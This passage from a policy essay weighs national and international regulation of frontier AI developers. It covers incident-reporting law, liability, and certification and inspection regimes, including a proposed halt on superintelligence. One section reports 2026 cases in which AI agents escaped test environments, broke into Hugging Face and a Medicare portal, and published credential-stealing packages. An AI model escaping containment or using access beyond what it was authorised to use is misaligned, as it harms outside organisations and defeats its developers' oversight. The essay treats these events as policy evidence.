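Anton Leicht, a policy writer, also supports this approach. In *AI Is Not A Product*, he points out that product rules do not reach models that a company uses only internally. He also expects the distinction between user and developer to become less clear as AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, act for many people at once or on vague instructions. He goes further than Ball and Ramakrishnan in wanting governments to give up close control of specific harms, and accepts that some preventable scams and crimes would result. A government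 could regulate developers without giving up this control, and could keep the FDA's rules for biopsy tools.

A company might try to stay under the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought courts and regulators could deal with this, since banking and labour law already treat related companies as one. They also thought evasion would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

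They took a different objection more seriously. If models well behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons, rules for the biggest spenders would miss many of the developers that mattered. They admitted they had no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They recommended investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and argued that companies at the frontier would still need rules of their own.

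### Models that reached outside systems in 2026

When Ball and Ramakrishnan were writing, the danger from models under test was mostly hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. About 700 of the around 1,200 agents involved joined the attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. OpenAI publicly released one of the two models behind the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, while the incident was under way. It did not intend to release the other, which was mainly responsible. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

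No sector regulator had obvious authority over OpenAI at that point, because Hugging Face is not a hospital or a bank and the agents had no medical or financial purpose.

Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). The models had internet access because of a configuration error. If one of the three organisations had been a bank, its regulator could have examined the bank's defences but would probably have had no power over the tests, because Anthropic would not have been running them as a service to the bank.

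The Australian case came closest to a regulated field. An OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed the June breach in September. A government review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Health officials could improve the portal's security, but a regulator of medical products would have had no product to examine, and the developer was in another country.

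LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, mentions another case from May, in which OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

The authorities that regulate the creation of AI had the best claim to be involved, but even their powers were doubtful. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

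Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explained how that could be. The law covers four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents arguably deceived OpenAI, but they caused no injuries and limited financial harm, so the link to a future catastrophe was hard to establish. New York and Illinois define such incidents in the same way. Arnold and Llerena objected that governments need incident reports to find out how serious an event was, so it makes little sense to require proof of its seriousness first.

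OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. LawAI doubts that the EU's AI Act clearly required this. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, and "property" seems to mean physical things. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. The Act also applies mainly to models that a company has put on the EU market, so it applied more clearly to this attack because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved than it would have if the internal model had acted alone. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the Australian one.

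These cases support regulating companies more than regulating models or uses. Rules for users would not have covered developers' internal tests. A rule for models might not have covered the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack, because SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it and no one has publicly confirmed that this model exceeded the threshold. LawAI therefore recommends that California require frontier developers to report serious incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, whether released, internal or still in training.

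Evidence about what went wrong inside OpenAI supports the same conclusion. Months before the attack, two unnamed employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a *New York Times* report reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The employees said the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time. If their account is accurate, even a careful examination of the model would have missed part of the problem, because the company's decisions about supervision mattered as much as the model's abilities.

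A company-based law can still be weak. SB 53 already contains some duties of this kind. O'Melveny, a law firm, notes that large frontier developers must regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law has no systematic way to check compliance, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) noted before the incidents. LawAI adds that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its own risks less thoroughly. An executive order has since called for a wider definition of reportable incidents, and OpenAI, which once fought the law, has asked California to toughen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

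### Engineering failures, hacking law and liability

Not everyone thinks the incidents justify new regulation. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, denied that the OpenAI system had run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). Higgins argued that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that journalists had accepted the industry's dramatic version of events (2026, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*). If so, the problem was bad engineering, and the remedy might be better test environments and the ordinary law on hacking and damages.

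John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, went further and called the affair primarily a public relations story, because a company that describes its technology as dangerous also advertises how powerful it is (Hindustan Times, *‘Primarily a PR story’*). OpenAI may well have benefited from the attention. But Hugging Face reported the breach five days before OpenAI said anything about its role, and the Australian government confirmed the breach at Medicare, so the evidence for these events does not come from OpenAI alone.

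Existing hacking law may not fit AI agents, because it is harder to say who acted knowingly when the intruder is an agent. A person who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would be committing a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). In the OpenAI case, KQED noted that the company had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it found the intrusion, according to Above the Law.

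The law works better when a company intends its AI to enter someone else's systems. In March 2026 a federal court ordered Perplexity, an AI company, to stop using its browser agent to shop on Amazon for customers, as Wu recounts in a Harvard law journal. The judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to Truth on the Market's *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, and the company appealed. Perplexity offered its agent for this purpose, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic apparently did not mean their models to enter anyone else's systems. LawAI thinks there is a respectable argument for applying the Act to the testing incidents too, and wants prosecutors to try it. It also wants Congress to amend the Act to clearly cover developers who recklessly cause break-ins through AI agents.

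Even a better hacking law would not solve the problem of finding out what happened. A victim cannot sue until it knows who attacked it, and Hugging Face found out from OpenAI. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* reports that the agents' wider pattern of hacking and coordination took more than two months to come to light, and did so largely by accident. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, companies that come forward face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Stronger liability could discourage reporting further, because a company would have more to lose by admitting fault.

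Liability also takes effect after the damage is done. That may be enough for a break-in that loses a company some money and a few days' work. It is less useful against the disasters that worry Anderljung and colleagues, since a developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe and no payment would undo it. The prospect of being sued should make developers more careful, but the executives in the *New York Times* account were apparently willing to take the risk.

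The incidents may still justify regulation even if they were engineering failures. Aviation regulators inspect aircraft for poor maintenance, though aircraft have no intentions either. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, agrees with the sceptics that people should not blame the software. In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, she holds the organisation that built the agent and failed to contain it responsible. But she wants more than lawsuits, including compulsory testing, duties to report incidents and enforceable conditions that a company must meet before it releases autonomous capabilities.

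## Why might a regulator of AI creation need to be international?

A government can require only the companies it has power over to test their AI models. Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal, could pass the world's strictest testing law and still be exposed to agents that American companies run in the United States.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, lists cross-border harm among the reasons for governments to coordinate. A country can usually turn away unsafe cars at its border, but it has no such control over an AI agent that breaks into its computers over the internet. It depends on the government of the developer's country, which may not have enough reason to act.

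### Two states and two kinds of harm

In an example with invented numbers, two states both host frontier developers. A state gains 10 if its developers skip safeguards, because they finish sooner and earn more. But for each state whose developers skip safeguards, both states lose 8 apiece from the resulting accidents and misuse.

| | State B holds back | State B skips safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −8, B gets 2 |
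| **State A skips safeguards** | A gets 2, B gets −8 | A gets −6, B gets −6 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by skipping and 0 by holding back. If B skips, A gets −6 by skipping and −8 by holding back. A is better off by 2 if it skips, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore skip and end up at −6, although both would have had 0 if they had held back. Neither government misjudges its own interests, but each counts only its gain of 10 and its own loss of 8, and ignores the loss of 8 it causes the other.

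A state doesn't need a treaty to deal with a faulty hospital tool, because the benefits and harms both fall on its own patients. Suppose the state gains 10 from quicker diagnoses and loses 12 from missed tumours. It is 2 worse off, so it has reason to fix or ban the tool whatever other states do.

More generally, suppose that skipping safeguards benefits one state by *g* and harms each of *n* states, including that one, by *c*. A government that considers only its own interests will allow it if *g* is greater than *c*, but the world as a whole loses if *g* is less than *n* × *c*. International regulation is useful when *g* is between *c* and *n* × *c*, as in the example, where 10 is between 8 and 16.

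The argument from cross-border harm works best for dangers that a government would tolerate if it counted only the damage at home, which makes it slightly awkward for people who fear the worst from AI. If each state lost 12 instead of 8 by skipping safeguards, both would use them without any agreement. A government that believed a model could kill a large part of its own population should want to regulate it even without a treaty. The argument also doesn't help with a government that underestimates the danger, since that government would see little point in a treaty.

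### Which level of government should do the job?

In *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, the economist Oates (2002) saw a strong case for providing public services at the lowest level of government whose territory includes both their benefits and their costs. He noted that the question of which level should do what applies to regulation as well as spending. For AI, this principle would assign each task to the lowest level whose territory includes all the harm from getting it wrong.

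The rule includes the word "lowest" because centralising also has drawbacks. *Optimal fiscal federalism* summarises Oates's original 1972 argument that central governments tend to provide the same thing everywhere, while local ones ignore effects on their neighbours. Oates gave two reasons for the uniformity. A central agency rarely knows what people in each place need, and even if it did, it would face political pressure to treat every place alike. A global regulator of medical AI would face both problems in setting rules for a teaching hospital in Boston and a rural clinic in Kenya.

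So the hospital tool belongs with a national regulator, and the creation of frontier AI belongs with an international one to the extent that its dangers cross borders. Many of those dangers don't cross borders. For example, if a developer's carelessness only meant that Americans got bad tax advice from a chatbot, the American government would have a strong incentive to deal with it.

Oates meant his principles as guidelines rather than firm rules, and he had in mind countries that already have a central government. He thought the guidelines were harder to apply even to the European Union, whose budget was too small for some of the tasks they would assign to it. There is no world government, so the guidelines can show that a task belongs at the global level, but not that any global body could do it.

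Another common argument for international rules is that countries would otherwise relax their own to attract companies. The evidence for such a "race to the bottom" is weaker than people tend to assume. In the 1980s the Reagan administration gave American states some environmental responsibilities, and Oates reported that the few studies of the episode found no decline in pollution-control spending or environmental quality. Countries competing over AI may behave differently from American states, which share a federal government. But the case for a global body is safer if it rests on harm that crosses borders than on the possibility that companies will move to countries with looser rules.

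### Could rivals restrain themselves?

The two-state example has a single round, but real governments can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this kind of interaction between two firms, which choose at every moment how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

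They found that the outcome depends mainly on how great the shared risk is:

- When the risk is low, the firms race.
- When it is high, racing at full speed forever is no longer a stable outcome, and the firms can restrain themselves out of self-interest.
- In between, both racing and restraint are stable, so what each firm does depends on what it expects from the other.

In the middle case, the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead, so a firm that stops while its rival carries on loses ground without removing the danger. An international body could help even without much power, because it could give each side reason to expect the other to hold back.

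Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide what it has built until deployment can gain a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency about internal capabilities is important. This is a reason to have someone inspect developers, though the inspector need not be a global regulator.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. Gan modelled the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months when three companies compete and 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint interests. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way. The numbers are illustrative, and several, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, come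 from another group's scenario.

Gan also separated two causes of the haste. Each company ignores part of the harm it does to the others, and each wants to win the contest for commercial leadership. The contest accounts for about 65% of the extra risk if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and about 44% if that chance is 25%. An agreement between governments would probably have to address the fear of falling behind as well as the harm.

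But a national law could impose a common rule on all the companies in one country. Gan's result therefore supports national regulation of American developers about as much as it supports a global body. The global body is needed to deal with whatever rivalry remains between countries.

### A deal among the few states that matter

If only a few states host frontier developers, those states may not need a global body. Klein and Patrick wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and China dominated the development of significant AI systems. In the two-state example, a deal between the two would be enough to raise both from −6 to 0.

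Small groups also negotiate faster. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while in the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon, Maas and Kemp used these figures to show how negotiations slow as more countries take part and the stakes rise (*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, 2020).

LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new bodies, notes that small, informal clubs such as the G7 tend to act quickly when their members already agree on most things. A club of like-minded democracies would leave out China, and a deal that included China would lack that broad agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union did cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons, but Klein and Patrick attributed much of that to mutually assured destruction and saw no equivalent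 in AI yet.

A small deal also leaves out the countries that have no frontier developers but suffer the harm. Suppose the example includes a third state of this kind, and each of the other two now gains 20 instead of 10 by skipping safeguards. If both skip, each gets 20 − 16 = 4, which is better than if both had held back, so they have no reason to make a deal. The third state gets −16, and the three together are 8 worse off. Whether a bilateral deal is enough therefore depends on how much of the harm falls on the two states making it.

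The number of states that a regulator needs to cover may also grow. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that takes $100 million of computing to train today would take about $1 million in four years. The newest models would still be expensive, but an agreement among only the countries that build them would no longer cover everyone who could build a dangerous model.

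A small group of countries could start an international regulator and let others join later. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and many other countries now accept its recommendations although no treaty requires them to.

### Regulating companies abroad

A government with a big enough market can regulate foreign companies without anyone else's agreement by making its rules a condition of selling there. The companies may then follow the same rules everywhere because running two versions of a product is expensive. This is best known as the "Brussels effect", which LawAI mentions along with discussion of a "California effect" and a "Beijing effect".

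One jurisdiction's rules for frontier AI seem likely to protect people elsewhere, because a developer usually trains one model for all its markets. A test it runs to satisfy the EU also protects people in Kenya. OpenAI's report to the European Commission about the Hugging Face attack suggests that American developers already take some notice of EU law.

The main weakness of using market access to regulate foreign developers is that it depends on their wanting to sell. The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models on the EU market, so a developer can keep a model for internal use or release it in Europe later than elsewhere. Small countries have even less power, since a developer can do without their customers. And a company that answers mainly to its own government, or builds models for its army, may not care about foreign markets.

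A country can also act abroad through export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Even this supposedly unilateral policy needed partners because, as Klein and Patrick pointed out, China could still look for equivalents in other countries. The United States therefore sought agreements with Japan and the Netherlands. Export controls may also slow down a rival without making its developers any more careful.

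### One institution or many?

If some international regulation is necessary, it could come from a single body or from several that overlap. Cihon and colleagues looked at how each arrangement had worked in other fields, such as trade, which is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization, and the environment, where responsibility is spread across hundreds of agreements.

Separate institutions can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged replacing ozone-damaging chemicals with HFCs. HFCs are potent greenhouse gases, so the treaty was making climate change worse, and the conflict lasted for decades. Separate institutions are also expensive. Poorer countries and campaign groups can't send people to every meeting, and each institution has to hire its own AI experts, who are scarce.

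A single body has different problems:

- **It is slow to set up.** The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. OpenAI released its first GPT model only eight years ago.
- **Companies may find it easier to capture.** Lobbyists have only one target. On the other hand, when there are many institutions, powerful countries and companies can afford to be in all of them and smaller ones can't.
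- **It can be wrong everywhere at once.** If its main safety test is flawed, every country relies on a flawed test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts less experimentation by regulators among the costs of coordination, along with limits on national sovereignty.
- **It may have to choose between strict rules and wide membership.** Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate, and the United States later left anyway.

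Cihon and colleagues took neither side. They thought a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be good, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because an ineffective institution can block better ones. For the time being, they recommended monitoring whether existing institutions were filling the gaps. They also suspected that the real obstacle might be geopolitical. The World Trade Organization had American support, and if a new body lacked the support of powerful states, being central would not be enough to give it power.

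They were writing in 2020 about AI in general, from driverless cars to autonomous weapons. A body that dealt only with the creation of frontier AI would have a narrower and more coherent task, which fits their advice. It would still be slow to set up. They expected long negotiations when a few states have much more at stake in a technology than the rest and when companies know more about it than governments do, and both are true of frontier AI.

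Klein and Patrick thought a single global institution was unrealistic and expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. They saw advantages in this, because different institutions can work on different problems, such as scientific assessment and military uses, and each can have the members that suit its task. Countries can also begin with informal commitments when a treaty isn't feasible. Klein and Patrick also saw drawbacks, because the institutions can leave gaps or duplicate each other's work, and dissatisfied countries can turn to a different institution or set up a rival one.

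Their argument is mainly against having one institution do everything. It still allows for a global body that oversees the creation of frontier AI while other bodies deal with weapons or help poorer countries get access to the technology. The risk of rival bodies is a more serious problem for the proposal, because developers could then work under whichever was more lenient.

### The UN advisory body's answer in 2024

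The UN Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members from 33 countries serving in a personal capacity. Its task included considering a new international agency, but its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), did not recommend one.

The members' reasons were largely practical. They concluded during their consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They concentrated on near-term risks and on what the UN could achieve within a year. Their proposals instead included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

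They also doubted that existing agencies were good models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deals with specific materials and with weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide, but the UN advisory body expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide. The International Civil Aviation Organization can easily separate civilian aircraft from military ones, which isn't possible with general-purpose AI. These objections are weaker against a body that oversees the few companies able to train frontier models than against one that tries to control every dangerous use of AI, at least while training needs huge numbers of advanced chips.

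The advisory body left open the possibility of an agency later. Signs that it was time to reconsider could include the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, or indications of "superintelligence".

The Hugging Face attack is relevant to the first two of these, since containment failed and the victim could not tell whose agents had attacked it. A supporter of an agency could reasonably argue that the "prospect" of uncontainable systems is now real. A sceptic could answer that people regained control within days and that OpenAI traced the agents.

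The advisory body thought governments should act without waiting for certainty, because AI moves so fast and is so opaque that a response might come too late if it began only after a threat had emerged. It also gave an example of how long international agreement can take. Governments first agreed on limits to chemical weapons at The Hague in 1899, and concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993.

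## How would a global regulator of frontier AI work?

An international AI institution could do a great deal without regulating anyone. Ho and colleagues listed eight functions it might have, and four of them are closer to science or aid: supporting safety research, building agreement among experts, developing frontier AI, and giving more countries access to it. The other four are regulatory:

- setting standards for how companies develop and release AI
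- helping governments put the standards into practice
- monitoring compliance, for example through audits or licences
- controlling the ingredients of AI, such as advanced chips

Standards and advice may be enough where governments want safe AI but don't know how to test for it. Ho and colleagues saw more need for monitoring where states have a reason to undercut each other, like the two states in the earlier example.

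Monitoring can be more or less intrusive. Under the Paris climate agreement, countries report on themselves. The international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering check whether each country has adopted the right laws, and sometimes whether it enforces them. The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants. Ho and colleagues warned that states are harder to persuade when monitoring is more intrusive. Negotiators struggled over verification for the Chemical Weapons Convention and never agreed on it for the Biological Weapons Convention.

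A few proposals would have the international body build frontier AI itself. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes the "island" suggested by Ian Hogarth, the chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, where a joint laboratory would study superintelligence in a secure facility and nobody else would be allowed to do such research. The island would still require a regulator to check that nobody else was doing this research. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) thought it too soon to tell whether the most feasible option would be an international monopoly, a system based on verification, or limits on the spread of the technology.

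### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, an approach known as jurisdictional certification. Members would agree on minimum standards, and the organisation would check whether each country's laws and regulator met them. It would leave companies to national regulators and would not license developers or approve models itself.

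Aviation works in much the same way. In 1944, delegates from more than 50 nations met in Chicago and agreed to create the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* explains that ICAO's standards now fill 19 technical annexes, which national regulators implement and enforce. The delegates agreed on matters such as weather reports and pilot licences but never settled their main economic dispute. The United States wanted open competition, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They left routes and fares to deals between individual countries.

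Regroup Playbook suggests that an AI body could similarly agree on technical rules and leave disputes over chip exports to smaller groups. Trager and colleagues would link trade and safety more closely, using trade to enforce the safety rules. Each member would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country advanced chips. Ho and colleagues compared such import bans to the way states keep out flights from countries without ICAO certification.

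The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies on similar pressure to fight money laundering. It reviews each country's laws and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier.

Sanctions often fail because each country would rather others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A member that kept importing from uncertified countries could lose its own certificate, so members would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

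The penalty for staying outside might not need to be very large. In the two-state example, a state gained only 2 by skipping safeguards, so losing access to foreign markets would change its decision if the loss were greater than 2. But a state loses little from exclusion while the organisation has few members, so the first members would have to join for other reasons. Trager and colleagues accept that the system may have to start with a small group.

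Certification also helps protect secrets. An American developer would deal only with an American regulator, so it would not have to open its laboratory to international inspectors who might pass what they saw to a rival state. Countries that can't afford their own inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a car whether its maker used an uncertified model to design the brakes. It would be easier to block a chatbot or a company that sells access to a model over the internet.

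A bigger difficulty is that the United States, where many of the leading developers are, has no binding federal rules for them. The country would probably fail certification unless the minimum standards were very weak, and the other members would then have to cut themselves off from American AI. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports a milder idea, in which middle powers such as India, Japan and Brazil would make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and independent audits. The requirement would apply to companies, so an American developer could comply even if its government did nothing.

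### Inspecting chips and data centres

OpenAI's leaders have proposed an authority modelled on the IAEA that could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards", as Regroup Playbook recounts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes such a system in detail. Its International AI Agency would have the IAEA's three tasks: developing safeguards, monitoring and inspecting, and spreading the benefits of the technology. The agency would inspect companies and data centres directly, although Belfield thinks this differs from certification only in degree.

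The plan relies on the enormous amount of computing power, or "compute", needed to train a frontier model. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations. When Belfield wrote, several governments had adopted or were considering thresholds of around 10²⁶ FLOP, above which a developer would face extra scrutiny.

Compute is relatively easy to track. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield expected that the regulator would need to watch only five to ten developers. He cited a projection that the largest training run of 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-4, and consume as much electricity as a city of a million people. A project of that size would be hard to hide.

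Regroup Playbook objects that AI is software that people can easily copy and change, which makes nuclear-style verification nearly impossible. Belfield answers that this is true of the finished model but not of its training, which needs expensive equipment and a lot of energy. This is a good answer, but it means inspectors have to act early, because counting the chips that trained a model won't help once a thief has copied its weights.

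Belfield would start with national rules and make them stricter in stages. Developers would first have to notify their government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit a written case that a run was acceptably safe, as the operator of a nuclear plant does, and eventually they might need permission to begin. Governments would also set security requirements and authorise the release of high-risk models. The international agency would make these national rules more consistent and check that governments were applying them. It could begin by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, then move on to remote monitoring and later to visits to data centres.

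The IAEA also began modestly. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and Belfield counted 178 member states by 2024.

A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to take part. Modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would allow a country to import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified that country's rules. A registry would give each chip a unique identity.

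Belfield's starting point has become weaker since he wrote. At the time, a US executive order required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which left no American rules for an international agency to harmonise.

### One training run under certification and inspection

Suppose a developer in State A plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the run will take nearly five months. The table assumes each system is fully in place.

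| | Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Inspection (Belfield) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets notice of the run? | State A's regulator, if the international standards require notice | State A's regulator, which shares information with the international agency |
| What do they test? | State A's regulator applies at least the agreed minimum tests to the model | Independent experts test the model during and after training, and auditors check the data centre |
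| Who can stop the run? | State A's regulator | State A's regulator, perhaps after the agency finds a violation |
| What if State A refuses to take part? | Members ban imports that contain its AI and may refuse to sell it chips | Members refuse to sell it advanced chips |

Neither system gives the global body power to switch off the computers itself. The systems differ mainly in how soon the body would find out that something was wrong, and whether it would depend on State A to tell it.

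Suppose the developer declares only half of its chips and starts a second, secret run on the rest. Under certification, State A's regulator has to catch this. If the regulator ignores the run because the government wants to win the AI race, the global body may not find out until it next reviews the regulator. It could then withdraw State A's certificate, but that would punish every company in the country that exports AI products.

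Inspections give the agency a chance to detect a secret training run directly. Belfield mentions a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to solve its puzzle in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is calculating, which protects the developer's secrets.

Suppose State A refuses to take part. A ban on selling it chips would hurt only gradually, because the chips State A already owns would keep working, and would hurt less if State A could make its own. A ban on importing its AI could hurt at once if State A sells a lot of AI abroad, but would do little to a state that builds models only for its army.

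Trager and colleagues left out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. They expected serious risks to appear first in the private sector and thought arms control would take longer. Leaving it out makes certification easier to negotiate, but a government could move a forbidden project into its defence ministry.

It is also unclear whether either system would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The danger came from how OpenAI tested its agents, which a regulator that approves training runs might never examine. Belfield does want evaluations during training, and the rules for those could require isolated test environments. Certification could help with reporting afterwards. Regroup Playbook points out that people in aviation can report honest mistakes without fear that a court will use the report against them. Similar protection might encourage AI developers to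 come forward sooner.

### Enforcing a halt

Certification and inspection both assume that developers will keep building more powerful models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that they should stop. It is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI. It defines superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The researchers believe nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue human goals, and that building one too early could lead to human extinction.

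The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its executive council. The rules for a new training run would depend on its size:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which Belfield's scrutiny begins. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so it would have been illegal. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build AI for specific purposes, such as self-driving cars. The FDA's work on biopsy tools would continue much as before, although the general-purpose models those tools are built on would stop improving.

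Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but would need years to train a prohibited model.

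The agreement would also ban some research, because better algorithms could make up for having fewer chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and a government could abuse its powers to track researchers and centralise computing. They reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. Only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon will find this persuasive. Someone who doubts this would see the surveillance as a definite harm and the benefit as speculative.

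The United States and China would both have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. That was not true in the two-state example, but it can be true when the shared risk is high enough, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of competing firms. Martin and Kelly admit that neither government is worried enough to sign an agreement on mutual restraint now.

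The halt would end when conditions were safer. These conditions could include a multi-year record of solving the problem of controlling AI, and an international project that everyone can monitor. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and then "other means at their disposal".

### Which nuclear inspection tools carry over?

States need a way to check compliance with whatever rules they agree on. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are confident that outsiders can verify and independently audit constraints on the development and deployment of frontier AI. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses and discussed three in detail.

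She thought the IAEA's database of public information was the easiest to copy. Its software collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries they cover. Independent researchers could build a version for AI without any government's permission.

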